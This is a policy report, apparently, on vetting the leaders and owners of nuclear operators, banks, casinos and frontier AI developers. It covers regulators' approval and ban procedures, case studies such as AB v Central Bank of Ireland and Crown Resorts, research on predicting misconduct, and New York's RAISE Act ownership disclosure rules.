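The findings about GPU Nuclear and TEPCO both rested on who was in charge, what the company had done wrong, and how it had responded. The response is the most informative of these but also the easiest to stage, because any company that wants permission to run its reactor again will hire trainers and commission an independent report.

A better test is to compare what a company reports with what inspectors find independently. Suppose inspectors make surprise visits to two plants and find 20 faults at each. If one plant had already recorded 18 of them and the other only four, the first is much more likely to be candid and attentive. Counting reported faults would make the first plant look worse and encourage companies to report less.

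Inspectors can also trace how the company handled a single old problem. With TEPCO's gates, they could ask who first noticed the fault, whom they told, who decided not to replace the system, and what reasons they gave at the time. Inspectors would probably learn more about the company from the answers than from a survey of 4,000 employees who know what their employer hopes to hear. Confidential interviews can help them check whether the paperwork is accurate.

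None of this can prove that a company will behave well in future, especially if its leaders change, so it makes sense to repeat the tests after the restart, when the company has less reason to be on its best behaviour.

### What banks and nuclear plants could learn from each other

The table compares the American nuclear rules with the British banking rules.

| Who | Nuclear power (US) | Banking (Britain) |
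|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | No personal licence | Regulator's approval before starting |
| Staff whose mistakes could do serious harm | NRC licence for control-room operators | Employer's yearly certificate, which the regulators plan to end |
| Anyone with access to sensitive areas | Background, psychological and drug checks by the employer | No comparable check |
| The company | Technical ability, finances, character | Resources, management, suitability |

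Bank supervisors could use a simulator too. Paul Flowers passed his interview by talking sensibly about how to run a board. A supervisor could instead have a candidate for chair spend a day chairing a simulated bank that is losing deposits, with incomplete figures and a chief executive who insists that everything is fine. A candidate who didn't understand capital would have trouble hiding it. This would cost more than an interview, so it would suit only the top posts at large banks, and supervisors would need to check that the scores predict performance in the job.

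They could also borrow condition 36 and require a bank that wants to halve its risk department to show in advance who would do the work. This would be more useful than vetting the head of risk again, since even an excellent head of risk needs staff.

Nuclear regulators, in turn, could adopt bank regulators' power to reject one person. Finding that a company has bad character is drastic because it can close a power station. GPU Nuclear estimated that keeping Unit 1 shut cost its customers $6.7 million a month. The NRC denied that economics had influenced its decision, but any regulator will hesitate to use a power with such large side effects. A bank supervisor who doubted Dieckamp's honesty could have kept him off the board while the company carried on. The NRC can also ban individuals, but they do not need its approval before they take charge.

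Britain's statements of responsibilities would also be useful in a nuclear plant. If TEPCO had needed to name the senior manager responsible for the security gates, the NRA would have known whom to ask when the maintenance contract ended in 2018.

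## Making the decision, hearing appeals and removing people

Once a regulator has finished its checks, it can approve the candidate, approve them with conditions or for a limited time, or refuse. Firms withdraw many doubtful applications before a decision because the regulator privately warns them that it may refuse.

### Conditions, time limits and withdrawals

*Part V Performance of Regulated Activities* (2018), part of Britain's financial services statute, allows regulators to attach any conditions they consider appropriate to a senior manager's approval, or to approve the person only for a limited period. A condition suits a problem the candidate can fix, such as having too many other directorships. A time limit suits a temporary need, so if a bank's head of risk resigns, for example, the regulator could approve an inexperienced deputy for nine months while the bank recruits someone more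 senior.

The ECB distinguishes between conditions, obligations and recommendations. A candidate who does not meet a condition is not considered suitable. Failing to meet an obligation does not automatically undo the approval, but the ECB can take enforcement action. Recommendations are not binding.

A British firm can withdraw its application at any time before the decision, but only if the candidate agrees. According to the FCA's *How we assess senior management function applications*, a candidate who objects can have the assessment completed without the firm's support. Few candidates have much reason to insist on this, because the FCA publishes a record of any refusal, and an approval would cover only a job at a firm that no longer wants to appoint them.

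The Complaints Commissioner (2018), who reviewed complaints against Britain's financial regulators, considered the case of a candidate who had voluntarily helped the FCA with an investigation at one firm and then moved to another, which applied for approval. The FCA wrote that it was "minded to refuse", and the firm withdrew the application with the candidate's consent. A second application ended the same way. The candidate felt "tainted" and believed they had done nothing wrong, but there was no formal decision to appeal against. The commissioner rejected the complaint because the candidate could have taken the case to the FCA's decision-making committee without the firm, but criticised the lack of clear information about that option.

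### How many candidates fail

The FCA's *Theme 1* statistics show that 6,252 of 6,780 applications for senior managers succeeded in the year to March 2025, or 92%. Most of the other 528 were withdrawn rather than refused. Across the FCA's authorisation work, withdrawals fell from 809 in 2023–24 to 389 in 2025–26, though these figures may include applications for firms as well as individuals. The FCA attributes the fall to clearer guidance and more contact with firms before they apply. That is plausible, but greater leniency by the FCA could also explain it.

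According to the ECB's annual report for 2025, banks notified it of 1,672 appointments that year. It had concerns about 40.85% of them, mostly about time commitment, experience or conflicts of interest. It imposed 27 conditions and 122 obligations and made four recommendations. In 30 cases, or just under 2%, the bank withdrew after the ECB signalled that it might refuse. Investors also rarely failed. Three withdrew for the same reason, in a year when the ECB received 110 new notifications of large stakes.

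Most of the ECB's concerns about candidates seem to have led to no formal action. It had concerns about roughly 683 candidates. It issued 153 conditions, obligations and recommendations, which affected at most 153 people, and another 30 candidates withdrew. Apart from any it refused, the ECB presumably approved the remaining 500 or so without attaching anything. Some of them will have explained themselves or given up an outside post before the decision, but the ECB may have let the matter drop for others.

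Low refusal figures can come from either strong or weak screening. Suppose 100 unsuitable people consider applying in each of two countries.

| | Strict regulator | Lenient regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Never apply | 80 | 0 |
| Withdraw after a warning | 18 | 18 |
| Refused | 2 | 2 |
| Approved | 0 | 80 |

Both regulators would report 18 withdrawals and two refusals. Nobody counts the people who never applied, and the statistics don't distinguish unsuitable people who were approved from other successful candidates. Regulators could at least count withdrawals after a warning separately, as the ECB does, since firms also withdraw applications because a candidate has taken another job.

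### The burden of proof and the right to reasons

In Britain the firm must satisfy the regulator that its candidate is fit and proper, according to the FCA's *SUP 10A.13 Application for approval and withdrawing an application for approval*. In Ireland the central bank may refuse a candidate if it considers them unfit or can't decide from the information it has. Either country can therefore refuse a candidate without anyone proving anything against them, whereas a ban requires proof to the usual civil standard.

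This difference is reasonable if a refused candidate can keep their current job or find another. It is harder to defend in a small industry where everyone hears about the refusal.

Candidates also have a right to respond and to know the reasons for a decision. Before the FCA refuses an application, it must send a warning notice and consider the reply. The ECB must hear the people affected and explain its decision. Giving reasons makes an appeal possible. It can also improve the decision, because an official who has to write down why an answer was inadequate may notice that the question was unclear.

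A candidate who wins an appeal may still not get the job. The Upper Tribunal in Britain and its Irish counterpart can only uphold the regulator's refusal or send the case back for a new decision, and by then the firm may have hired someone else.

### The Irish tribunal case

The Irish Financial Services Appeals Tribunal's *AB v The Central Bank of Ireland* (2024) shows how an assessment can go wrong. AB, whose name the tribunal withheld, was already approved as a director or chair of 17 regulated entities in Ireland. In June 2021 the investment fund Redhedge applied to make him a director and its chair. Nobody questioned his honesty, but the Central Bank refused in December 2022 because it thought he didn't know enough about the rules and the job.

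The Central Bank had good reason to look closely at AB. He had chaired another fund, Ruvercap, whose investors may have lost about €230 million. Ruvercap's board learned of the trouble in February or March 2019, but the Central Bank apparently found out only in October.

The tribunal found that the Central Bank had treated AB unfairly at all three stages. Officials did not tell him before the first interview that they would ask about Ruvercap in depth. Some of their questions were extraordinarily complex, and there was confusion about what kind of bonds Redhedge would trade. The main questioner kept his screen blank throughout and never explained why.

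That official had taken part in the investigation of Ruvercap and also played a major role in the second interview, which lasted a day. Ruvercap takes up 90 to 100 pages of the transcript. AB testified that he was given a white folder but had no chance to refer to it while officials asked him detailed questions about regulations.

A third official, new to the case, made the final decision. She relied on the two interviews, so their flaws carried over into her conclusions. AB had sent her a point-by-point rebuttal and statements from experienced people, including Margaret Cullen, who had run a university course for fund directors. The official only "noted" the statements, and the tribunal held that she should have dealt with the main arguments and explained why she rejected them. At one point she also asked for a "very clear" understanding of the rules, although the published standard requires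 only a "clear" one.

The Central Bank argued that AB had to prove the decision wrong, and that the case was about one appointment, not his livelihood. But it did not call any officials involved as witnesses, so much of his evidence went unchallenged. The tribunal decided that the refusal affected his ability to earn a living, because standing with the Central Bank matters so much in this small market. It ordered a new assessment by different people within 90 days.

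The tribunal did not find that AB was fit for the job. At the hearing he couldn't remember the name of the bonds that had failed or the company behind them, and he seemed unsure how much investors had lost. A fair interview might well have ended in the same refusal, but the Central Bank's procedure made its decision impossible to defend.

### Enria's recommendations

After this defeat, the Central Bank asked Andrea Enria, who had chaired the ECB's supervisory board until the end of 2023, to examine how it vetted people. His *Fitness and Probity Review* (Enria, 2024) concluded that the bank's standards and results were similar to those of other regulators. In 2023, the bank approved 2,603 applications, while firms withdrew 279. Similarity to other regulators does not show whether any of them correctly identified unsuitable people.

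Most of Enria's proposals concerned fairness:

- candidates should get an agenda before the interview, which should last no more than 90 minutes
- they should be able to bring a lawyer or note-taker, and to comment on the written record
- a single unit should handle applications, separately from the officials who investigate misconduct
- a senior panel that had not worked on the case should decide on possible refusals
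- the whole process should normally take no more than 90 days.

Enria also wanted to end what the industry calls a "slow no", in which a regulator delays until the firm gives up. The Central Bank never decided on the applications other funds made for AB in 2020. If a firm withdraws an application against the candidate's wishes, Enria would let the candidate complain to someone independent. The complaint could not revive the application, but the candidate would get an explanation.

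The Central Bank interviewed so few fund directors that an interview could damage someone's reputation. Enria suggested more interviews, especially with people who hold many posts. This would also help the Central Bank learn more about directors such as AB before one of their funds got into trouble.

Enria insists that a refusal is not a ban, because someone can be unfit for one post and fit for another. That makes sense for a manager who moves from a small broker to a large bank. The argument is less convincing for AB, who held similar posts at other funds. If he didn't understand the rules well enough to chair Redhedge, the Central Bank should have worried about some of those funds too.

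By June 2026 the Central Bank had carried out all 12 of Enria's recommendations, according to William Fry's *Fitness & Probity Review*. A new Gatekeeping Decisions Committee began work on 1 March 2025. This account of progress comes from the Central Bank itself, and a contested refusal would be a better test of the reforms.

### Changes after approval

An approval can become out of date when the person's circumstances or the job changes. A criminal charge, a bankruptcy or an investigation by another regulator may raise doubts about a director's propriety. A new outside post may leave them too little time. If a bank triples in size or moves into complex trading, its head of risk may no longer have the right experience. Firms are more likely to overlook this last kind of change because no single event prompts them to check.

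Banks have to report such changes, but a duty to report works worst when the change concerns the chief executive, because the people who would report it usually work for that executive. Whistleblowers can partly make up for this. The ECB received 416 whistleblower reports in 2025, of which 155 alleged breaches within its remit. About 80% of those concerned governance, a category that includes fit-and-proper requirements. The ECB mostly followed up by reviewing documents it already had or asking the bank for more. Only 3% of its main follow-up actions were interviews with the people accused.

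Reassessment will matter more in Britain if the regulators move some senior roles to notification, because they may then not look closely at a person until something has gone wrong.

Some regulators can also suspend people before a case is over. American bank regulators can do this immediately if a banker's presence puts the bank at risk, and they can suspend someone charged with a serious crime of dishonesty without waiting for the trial. This protects depositors during an investigation that may last years. But a bank can't go that long without a chief executive, so one who is suspended and later cleared may have no job to return to.

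### A one-year ban that lasted six years

In Ireland, a person can agree to a ban or contest it. If they contest it, the Central Bank of Ireland must ask the High Court to confirm it, according to the bank's *Central Bank statement on High Court judgment* (2026). In April 2026 the court refused to confirm a ban for the first time, in a case that embarrassed the Central Bank as much as AB's case had.

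 RTÉ, Ireland's public broadcaster, counts only these two defeats, though earlier ones may have gone unreported.

Simmons & Simmons' *No fair procedures applied by the Central Bank of Ireland* (2026) identifies the case as *Central Bank of Ireland v CD*. It concerned the former chief executive of a fund management company. The Central Bank banned him for a year because he had not told it about an internal investigation into a fund manager at the company's British arm. His lawyers had advised him that he did not have to. According to RTÉ, the judge found it "unfathomable" that investigators had not given him an oral hearing. The official who decided on the ban interviewed him but never asked about the allegation that he had been untruthful.

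He resigned in February 2020, the Central Bank issued the ban two years later, and the court published its judgment in April 2026. He told RTÉ that he had been unable to work for a regulated fund throughout. Anyone facing a short ban therefore has a strong reason to accept it, even if they think it is wrong.

These events took place before Enria's review, so they do not show that the reforms failed. They also involved enforcement, which the review did not cover. The Central Bank has since commissioned an independent review of its enforcement work too, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Central Bank commissions independent review of enforcement activities*.

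### Three ways to ban a person

A ban goes further than a refusal because it also applies at other firms. The table compares the orders available to British financial regulators, American bank regulators and the NRC.

| | British prohibition order | US bank removal order | NRC order |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the regulator must show | The person is not fit and proper | Misconduct, a harmful effect or personal gain, and dishonesty or serious disregard for the bank's safety | Deliberate misconduct, or knowingly giving false or incomplete information that matters |
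| Where the ban applies | Certain roles or all regulated finance | All insured banks | Work under NRC licences |
| How long it lasts | Usually until the regulator lifts it | Usually until the regulator lifts it | Usually up to five years |

Suppose a bank nearly fails because its head of risk honestly misunderstood its loans. British regulators can ban someone for incompetence alone. An American regulator would have to show that the head of risk wilfully or continually disregarded the bank's safety, which a single honest mistake would not prove. The NRC's rule would not cover a comparable mistake at a nuclear plant, because it applies only to people who knew they were breaking a requirement. Recklessness, the basis for Jes Staley's ban in Britain, would not be enough under the NRC's rule either.

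The NRC's rule usefully reaches almost anyone whose work affects a plant's compliance, including contractors and their staff. But it is hard to prove what someone knew. In 2006 the NRC banned David Geisen, a former engineering manager at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, for five years over false statements about inspections of the reactor's lid, where acid had eaten a large hole. A federal jury convicted him in 2007 over statements to the NRC. Two years later the NRC's own judges lifted the ban by two votes to one. They were not persuaded that he had known the statements were false, although the jury had concluded that he had, under a stricter standard of proof.

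Bans are rare compared with approvals. The FCA issued 30 final notices in 2025–26, including penalties for firms as well as action against individuals. Bans can also end, and a person whose Irish ban is over may apply even for the role they lost. O'Brien notes in *Fitness and Probity Prohibition Notices Under the Spotlight* that the new employer must still be satisfied that they are fit and proper.

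### Crown Resorts

Regulators sometimes conclude that a whole company has become unsuitable. Crown Resorts ran casinos in Melbourne and Perth and was about to open one in Sydney when journalists reported in 2019 that criminals were laundering money through its casinos. James Packer owned more than a third of the company through a private firm.

New South Wales appointed Patricia Bergin, a former judge, to investigate Crown. Her February 2021 report found the company unsuitable to run the Sydney casino. Criminals had probably laundered money through the bank accounts of two Crown subsidiaries. Crown had also dealt with "junket" operators, who bring wealthy gamblers to casinos, despite the operators' links to organised crime, and had exposed its staff in China to the risk of arrest.

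Packer left the board in 2018, but Crown kept giving him confidential information, and Bergin found that his influence had harmed the company. A check limited to job titles would have missed him, although his large shareholding made him easier to identify than most hidden leaders.

The chief executive and several directors, including two who represented Packer's firm, left within weeks of the report. Crown could not hope to get its licence while they stayed, so the regulators did not need to ban them individually. This was quick, but it meant nobody had to decide how much each director was to blame.

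In Melbourne, a royal commission under Raymond Finkelstein, another former judge, also found Crown unsuitable in October 2021. Finkelstein nevertheless advised against cancelling the licence immediately, because closing the casino would hurt employees and others who had done nothing wrong. Victoria instead appointed a special manager to oversee the casino for two years, with access to its records and the power to give it directions. Under a new law, Crown would then lose the licence unless the regulator was satisfied that it had become suitable. Crown therefore had to prove that it had changed, which TEPCO did not have to do in Japan.

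Regulators in all three states vetted Blackstone, an American investment company, before it bought Crown for A$8.9 billion in June 2022. Victoria's regulator found the Melbourne casino suitable in March 2024, and the New South Wales regulator found the Sydney casino suitable the following month. By then Crown also had a new board and new senior managers, and had stopped dealing with junkets.

Crown's case shows that routine reassessments can miss serious problems. Victoria's regulator reviewed the Melbourne casino every few years and had found Crown suitable in 2018. The two inquiries had more time and could question witnesses in public, but they also started with specific allegations from journalists, which a routine review usually lacks.

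Packer received more than A$3 billion for his shares. In 2023 a court ordered Crown, which Blackstone by then owned, to pay a A$450 million penalty for breaking money-laundering laws, mostly before the sale. Blackstone had probably allowed for such penalties in its offer, so Packer may have borne part of the cost through a lower price. Even so, Packer, the largest investor in an unsuitable company, left as a billionaire without being found personally unfit to own a casino.

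## Evidence on whether vetting works

Vetting can prevent harm only if the facts assessors look at help predict who will do harm, and regulators and firms act on them. Researchers have good evidence on prediction, at least for ordinary financial staff, but know much less about whether vetting regimes reduce harm.

### Past misconduct as a warning

The largest study, *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2016), covers about 1.2 million people who worked as financial advisers in the United States between 2005 and 2015. It uses their public records from BrokerCheck, a free online database run by FINRA. Only six of the database's 23 kinds of entry counted as misconduct, including criminal convictions, regulators' penalties and complaints that ended in a payment to the customer.

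In a typical year, 0.6% of advisers had new misconduct, and about 7% had a record of it. Advisers with a record were five times as likely as the average adviser to offend. The link held when Egan and colleagues compared advisers at the same firm, in the same county and year. The risk faded slowly. About 11% of offenders had another case a year later, roughly 4% in the fifth year and 1.5% in the ninth. This supports the FCA's practice of considering how recent an offence is.

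On the same figures, banning every adviser with a record would by itself prevent only a little over a third of new misconduct, if the 7% of advisers who have one are five times as risky as the average. In any one year, about 97% of the people banned would not have offended.

In *Do Investors Have Valuable Information About Brokers?*, FINRA economists Qureshi and Sokobin (2015) tested how well a broker's whole record predicts harm to customers. They followed 181,133 brokers who first registered in 2000 or later and probably dealt with the public. Their statistical model used each year's complaints, bankruptcies, disciplinary cases and job changes to estimate the chance that a broker would harm a customer the next year. Harm meant a complaint that led to an award or to a settlement above $10,000 (later $15,000).

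The fifth of brokers with the highest estimated risk accounted for 55.5% of the harm, and the lowest fifth for 3.8%. The model did almost as well on brokers whose data were not used to build it. But even in the riskiest fifth, only about one broker in 138 harmed a customer in a given year.

Qureshi and Sokobin also tried flagging everyone whose estimated risk was above average. This caught 71.1% of the 2,656 cases of harm but wrongly flagged 33% of the rest, or about 176 false alarms for every true case. An investor can tolerate that many false alarms because there are plenty of other brokers to choose from, but a regulator could hardly refuse a third of all honest applicants.

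The model performed better when it also used the records of a broker's coworkers, identifying 74.0% of the cases with slightly fewer false alarms. This result is consistent with the ECB's practice of asking candidates about failings at banks where they sat on the board.

SLCG Economic Consulting, a litigation consulting firm, objects that the study left out 85% of brokers, including those most likely to have engaged in misconduct. The omission matters a lot for estimates of how common misconduct is, but less for whether records predict it, since Egan and colleagues included all advisers and still found a strong link. Neither study could include undetected harm.

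### Executives with legal records

Evidence about advisers may not apply to chief executives, who rarely sell investments to pensioners. *Executives' "off-the-job" behavior, corporate culture, and financial reporting risk* (Davidson, Dey and Smith, 2015) examines the legal records of chief executives and finance chiefs. The offences included drink-driving, drug charges, domestic violence and speeding.

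In a preliminary 2011 version of their paper, Davidson and colleagues compared 110 firms that American regulators had accused of accounting fraud with 110 similar firms. When the alleged fraud began, 20% of the chief executives at the accused firms had a record, against 5% at the others. Executives with a record were also more likely to be named personally as perpetrators. Their records did not predict honest accounting mistakes or fraud by other people at the firm.

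A fact can help to predict harm and still be an unacceptable reason to reject a person. Davidson and colleagues also checked which chief executives owned expensive cars, boats and houses. Those who did were no more likely to commit fraud themselves, but fraud by others and accounting errors were more common at their firms, and became more so the longer they stayed. Qureshi and Sokobin found that male brokers were riskier than female ones, other things being equal.

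Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that their samples are small because background checks are expensive, and that the samples include only fraud that regulators caught. Executives with records may also end up at firms where fraud is easier.

A follow-up study partly avoids this last problem by comparing executives within the same firm. *Executives' Legal Records and the Deterrent Effect of Corporate Governance* (2020) reports that executives with legal records made more money from trading their own company's shares, especially if their offences were serious. Many companies forbid such trading at sensitive times, such as just before publishing results. These bans reduced the profits of executives who had only traffic offences, but apparently not of those with serious ones. This is a good argument for vetting, because it suggests that a firm's internal rules are least effective on executives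 with serious offences, who most need restraint.

### Whether experience helps

Competence is harder to study than honesty. In the FINRA study, brokers' exam scores did not improve the predictions. But everyone in the data had passed the exams, so the result doesn't show whether the exams keep out people who would have done worse.

The best-known evidence on boards comes from *Subprime Crisis and Board (In-)Competence*, in which Hau and Thum (2009) examined the careers of 593 supervisory board members, all non-executives, at Germany's 29 largest banks. They scored each member on 14 criteria for education, financial experience and management experience, then compared the boards' average scores with losses in 2007 and 2008 at the 25 banks for which they had figures.

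Only financial experience had a statistically clear link with losses. Hau and Thum calculate that an increase in experience of one standard deviation, a typical difference between banks, was associated with losses 46% lower relative to the bank's assets. Because their regression uses logarithms, the figure is closer to 37%, which is still large.

It is less certain whether the experience itself reduced the losses. State-owned banks had many politicians and officials on their boards, and lost about three times as much for their size as private banks. Among the owners' representatives, 20.9% at private banks had worked in American financial markets, compared with 2.6% at state-owned ones. But a reckless chief executive might also prefer directors who ask few questions. If so, the recklessness would explain both the weak board and the losses.

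To deal with this, Hau and Thum estimated each board's experience from two things a chief executive can't choose: whether the state owned the bank and how many directors were political appointees. The link between board experience and losses remained, but this method works only if state ownership affected losses solely through the board's experience. State-owned banks may have gambled because they had no viable business model, a possibility that Hau and Thum discuss.

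*Is Insufficient Supervisory Board Competence a Risk Factor for Banks?* (Hau, Radach and Thum, 2024) lists later studies from other countries. Most link board competence to better performance, but the results vary. At 20 Chinese banks, for example, financial experience was associated with higher returns, while education and management experience were associated with lower ones. Many of the studies measure profits, which are a poor guide to safety because a bank can earn good returns for years from risks that later ruin it.

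Based on this research, direct experience of the risks a bank takes seems to be a better sign for an assessor to look for than a degree or a career in general management.

### Whether regimes reduce harm

An ideal test of a vetting regime would compare firms subject to it with similar firms that are not. Researchers had a chance to make this comparison in Britain, because the senior managers regime covered banks years before most other financial firms.

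For its *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)* (2020), the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) reviewed its own data, surveyed its supervisors, interviewed practitioners, and sent questionnaires to senior managers and a balanced sample of 140 firms. The evaluation covered only firms that the PRA supervises, which excluded asset managers and other firms regulated only by the FCA.

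About 95% of the firms the PRA surveyed thought the regime was having a positive effect on individual behaviour. Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, puts the number of firms at 120, less than 10% of those regulated. The size of the sample matters less than how the firms were chosen and whether they answered frankly. If the PRA had picked 120 firms at random and they had all answered frankly, the margin of error would be only about four percentage points.

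A bigger problem is that the firms were telling their regulator what they thought of its rules. They were also judging their own conduct, and a "positive effect" could range from stopping a fraud to keeping better minutes. However, firms have good reason to complain about an expensive regime, and they did complain about slow approvals. Their answers are therefore reasonable evidence that senior managers pay more attention to their responsibilities, but weak evidence that the rules reduce harm.

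The number of reported breaches doesn't show whether vetting works either. According to Simmons & Simmons' *PRA Report*, the PRA received 16 reports of senior managers breaking its conduct rules in about four and a half years, when some 7,850 managers held approval. That is roughly one report a year for every 2,200 managers. The rate could be low because senior managers rarely break the rules or because firms rarely report them.

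Germany allows a before-and-after comparison, though again without a control group. Since 2009, German law has required bank boards to have the knowledge and experience to oversee managers, and the supervisor, BaFin, can check board members' qualifications. Hau and colleagues scored the boards of 17 surviving banks again in 2023 with the criteria they had used for 2008. Most scores had risen only slightly, and the banks with the least financial experience in 2008 were generally still behind. BaFin had rejected very few candidates.

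Even the small improvement might have happened without the law, since more people now have degrees. If the law barely changed board members' experience, it probably did little to prevent losses that way.

One firm's vetting can be undermined when other firms hire the people it removes. Egan and colleagues found that 48% of American financial advisers who committed misconduct left their firm in the following year, compared with 19% of other advisers. But 44% of those who left after misconduct found another job in the industry within a year. The firms that hired them tended to already employ more people with misconduct records, and were less likely to dismiss staff for new misconduct.

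Unlike English hospitals, the firms that hired financial advisers with records of misconduct could look up those records for free. Better references are therefore not enough if employers are willing to hire people with bad records. A misconduct rate of 0.6% among some 640,000 advisers implies nearly 3,900 with new cases in a typical year, but FINRA suspended or barred only about 700 in 2015.

Staff misconduct was also about 37% more common at firms where an owner or executive had a record. Bad leaders may encourage misconduct, or dishonest staff and leaders may choose the same firms. Either way, a regulator can learn something about the rest of the firm from a leader's record.

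### Screening 1,000 candidates

As with the personality tests for nuclear workers, even a fairly good screen makes many mistakes when serious harm is rare. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 candidates will later do serious harm. A screen that catches 40% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the other 980 would catch 8, miss 12 and wrongly flag 49.

| | Will do serious harm | Will not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
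| Flagged | 8 | 49 | 57 |
| Passed | 12 | 931 | 943 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 14% of the flagged candidates are dangerous, and the screen misses more dangerous people than it catches. A candidate who passes has about a 1.3% chance of being dangerous, compared with 2% before screening.

If the regulator refused everyone who was flagged, it would turn away about six good candidates for each dangerous one. This would be worthwhile if appointing one dangerous person does more than six times as much harm as replacing a good candidate with the next best. That is probably true of a large bank's chief executive but may not be of a junior mortgage adviser.

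The regulator could instead use the screen to decide whom to investigate further. Suppose investigators then clear 40 of the 49 harmless people and one of the eight dangerous ones. The regulator would refuse the remaining 16 candidates, seven of them dangerous.

The invented screen is also more accurate than some real evidence supports. In preliminary figures from Davidson and colleagues, 20% of chief executives at fraud firms had a legal record, compared with 5% of those at other firms. A screen with those rates would catch four of the 20 dangerous candidates and wrongly flag 49 others.

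### Screening 40 leaders

Now suppose that an industry has only 40 senior leaders and uses the same screen. The averages shrink to fractions of a person.

| | Average among 40 leaders |
|---|---|
| Will do serious harm | 0.8 |
| Dangerous and flagged | 0.3 |
| Dangerous and missed | 0.5 |
| Harmless but flagged | 2.0 |

There is a 45% chance that none of the 40 is dangerous. Including that case, a screen that works exactly as designed has a 73% chance of catching no dangerous person. A screen that flagged 5% of people at random would catch no dangerous person 96% of the time. With either screen, the most likely outcome is a few false alarms and no dangerous person caught, so the industry could not tell from its results which screen it had.

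To measure the 40% catch rate to within ten percentage points, researchers would need about 92 people who went on to do serious harm. If 2% of candidates do so, researchers would have to follow about 4,600 candidates. With eight of the 40 posts changing hands each year, this would take about 575 years.

Refusing candidates makes vetting even harder to evaluate, because the regulator never finds out what they would have done. Qureshi and Sokobin could check their model's predictions because the brokers it flagged kept working. A regulator could test its judgments of chief executives this way only by approving people it believed to be dangerous.

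A small industry has to rely on evidence from larger groups and on tests of its assessors. It could give two teams the same file to see whether they reach the same decision, or put a false claim into a practice file to see whether anyone notices. Such tests can reveal careless assessments, but they can't show that vetting prevents harm, even when it is done carefully.

### What vetting costs

Delay is the most obvious drawback of vetting. If the screen held up each of the 1,000 candidates for a month, the delays would total 83 years to catch eight dangerous people. A month matters little when a capable deputy can fill in, but much more when a bank is in trouble and needs a new leader quickly. Setting up a regime also takes work. Regulation Tomorrow's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) notes that the British regime had upfront costs for both firms and regulators.

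Candidates who never apply are harder to count, and the best ones can easily find work in an industry with less vetting. If 100 of the 980 harmless people in the example stayed away, the industry would lose about twice as many good candidates as the screen wrongly flagged. Evidence of such losses usually comes from firms that want lighter rules, so regulators should ask for specific cases.

Vetting can also make boards less diverse. The PRA's evaluation identified a lack of diversity in recruitment as an unintended consequence of the regime, according to DLA Piper's *PRA evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime*. A firm that wants a quick approval has good reason to choose someone who has already done the same job elsewhere.

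Hau and colleagues argue that aims such as diversity should not get in the way of choosing the best possible board. But under their scoring, a board made up entirely of people with financial careers would get the highest marks, and those people might all make the same mistake. Lehman Brothers' chief executive had worked there for almost 40 years when it collapsed. A bank needs several directors who understand its risks, but it can also have others who see those risks differently.

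The most serious harm from vetting may be false reassurance. Credit Suisse, which ran into a liquidity crisis in March 2023, had added the head of a drug company and an expert on self-driving cars to its board in 2015. Hau and colleagues quote a Swiss financial journalist, Dirk Schütz, who wrote that the Swiss supervisor had approved all such appointments with little scrutiny, much as the British one approved Paul Flowers. The supervisor's approval did not mean that the board understood banking, though one failure can't show that better directors would have saved the bank.

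A pass can even do harm if it makes other people less vigilant. In the example, the screen reduces the risk from 2% to about 1.3%. Suppose that auditors, colleagues and inspectors would normally stop half of the dangerous leaders before they did damage. If they trusted the assessment so much that they stopped only a fifth, the public would be slightly worse off than with no screen.

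## What governments already check at AI companies

From 1 January 2027, the largest frontier AI developers will have to tell New York State who owns them, but nobody will assess those owners. No American or EU law requires a regulator to approve the people who run such a company, apart from the security clearances that defence contractors need. Officials, boards and judges have still had to judge whether to trust particular leaders and investors in the industry, usually in a hurry and without agreed criteria.

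### New York's list of owners

Section 1428 of New York's General Business Law, *Large frontier developer disclosure* (New York State Legislature, 2026), prohibits a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs.

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, and a large developer as one that, together with its affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A start-up that has raised billions but sells nothing yet therefore doesn't have to file, however powerful its model is.

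A privately held developer must list in its statement everyone who beneficially owns 5% or more of it, or did in the previous five years, while a publicly traded developer lists only those who own 50% or more. The statement also includes the developer's names, addresses and three contacts. The developer must renew it every two years, or sooner if the model changes owners or other important facts change.

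The statements go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers. The office is still small. It got its first full-time hire in September, according to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026). By mid-November the office had opened registration, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

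A company that doesn't file a disclosure statement, or doesn't correct false information, faces a penalty of $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing. A year of penalties would total $365,000, or 0.07% of the minimum revenue for a large developer. The attorney general can also seek up to $1 million when a large developer fails to submit a document the act requires, and up to $3 million for later violations. This provision seems broad enough to cover the disclosure statement, though no court has ruled on it yet.

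Section 1428 does not let the office reject an owner. If a convicted fraudster owned 40% of a private AI company, the company could comply fully by naming the fraudster. It wouldn't have to name its chief executive, since the three contacts only need to answer the office's questions. The office can ask for more information on the form, including about leaders, but it would need a new power to act on the answers. It must publish the names of developers that have filed, but it does not have to name their owners.

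The same department is much more demanding with cryptocurrency companies. Their directors, senior managers and major investors must submit background reports, and the department considers the applicant's character and general fitness before it grants a licence. If the legislature wanted executives and investors at AI companies vetted too, the department would already have staff who know how to do it.

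New York's law may also face opposition from the federal government. The law firm Davis Polk notes that the governor signed the original act about a week after President Trump issued an order threatening lawsuits against states over their AI laws.

### How a stock market listing shortens the list

In the invented AI company, the two founders each own 5% of the shares, an investment fund owns 9% and an investment vehicle owns 20%. While the company is private, all four appear on its list. The act is stricter than the EU's rule for banks, which starts at 10%. A state fund that owned 40% of the vehicle would probably appear too, because its indirect stake would be 8%, but the act doesn't define "beneficially own", so the office will have to decide how to count indirect stakes.

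Once the company is listed, the threshold rises to 50%, and nobody owns half the shares. The founders together have 52.6% of the votes, and the act treats people who act in concert as one person. The founders would have to appear only if an "interest" in the company includes votes, which the act doesn't specify.

Anthropic's listing in November 2026 had the same effect. Amazon and Google would both have been on a private company's list, but neither is close to 50%. The founders' special share carries a narrow majority of the general vote and raises the same doubt about what counts as an interest.

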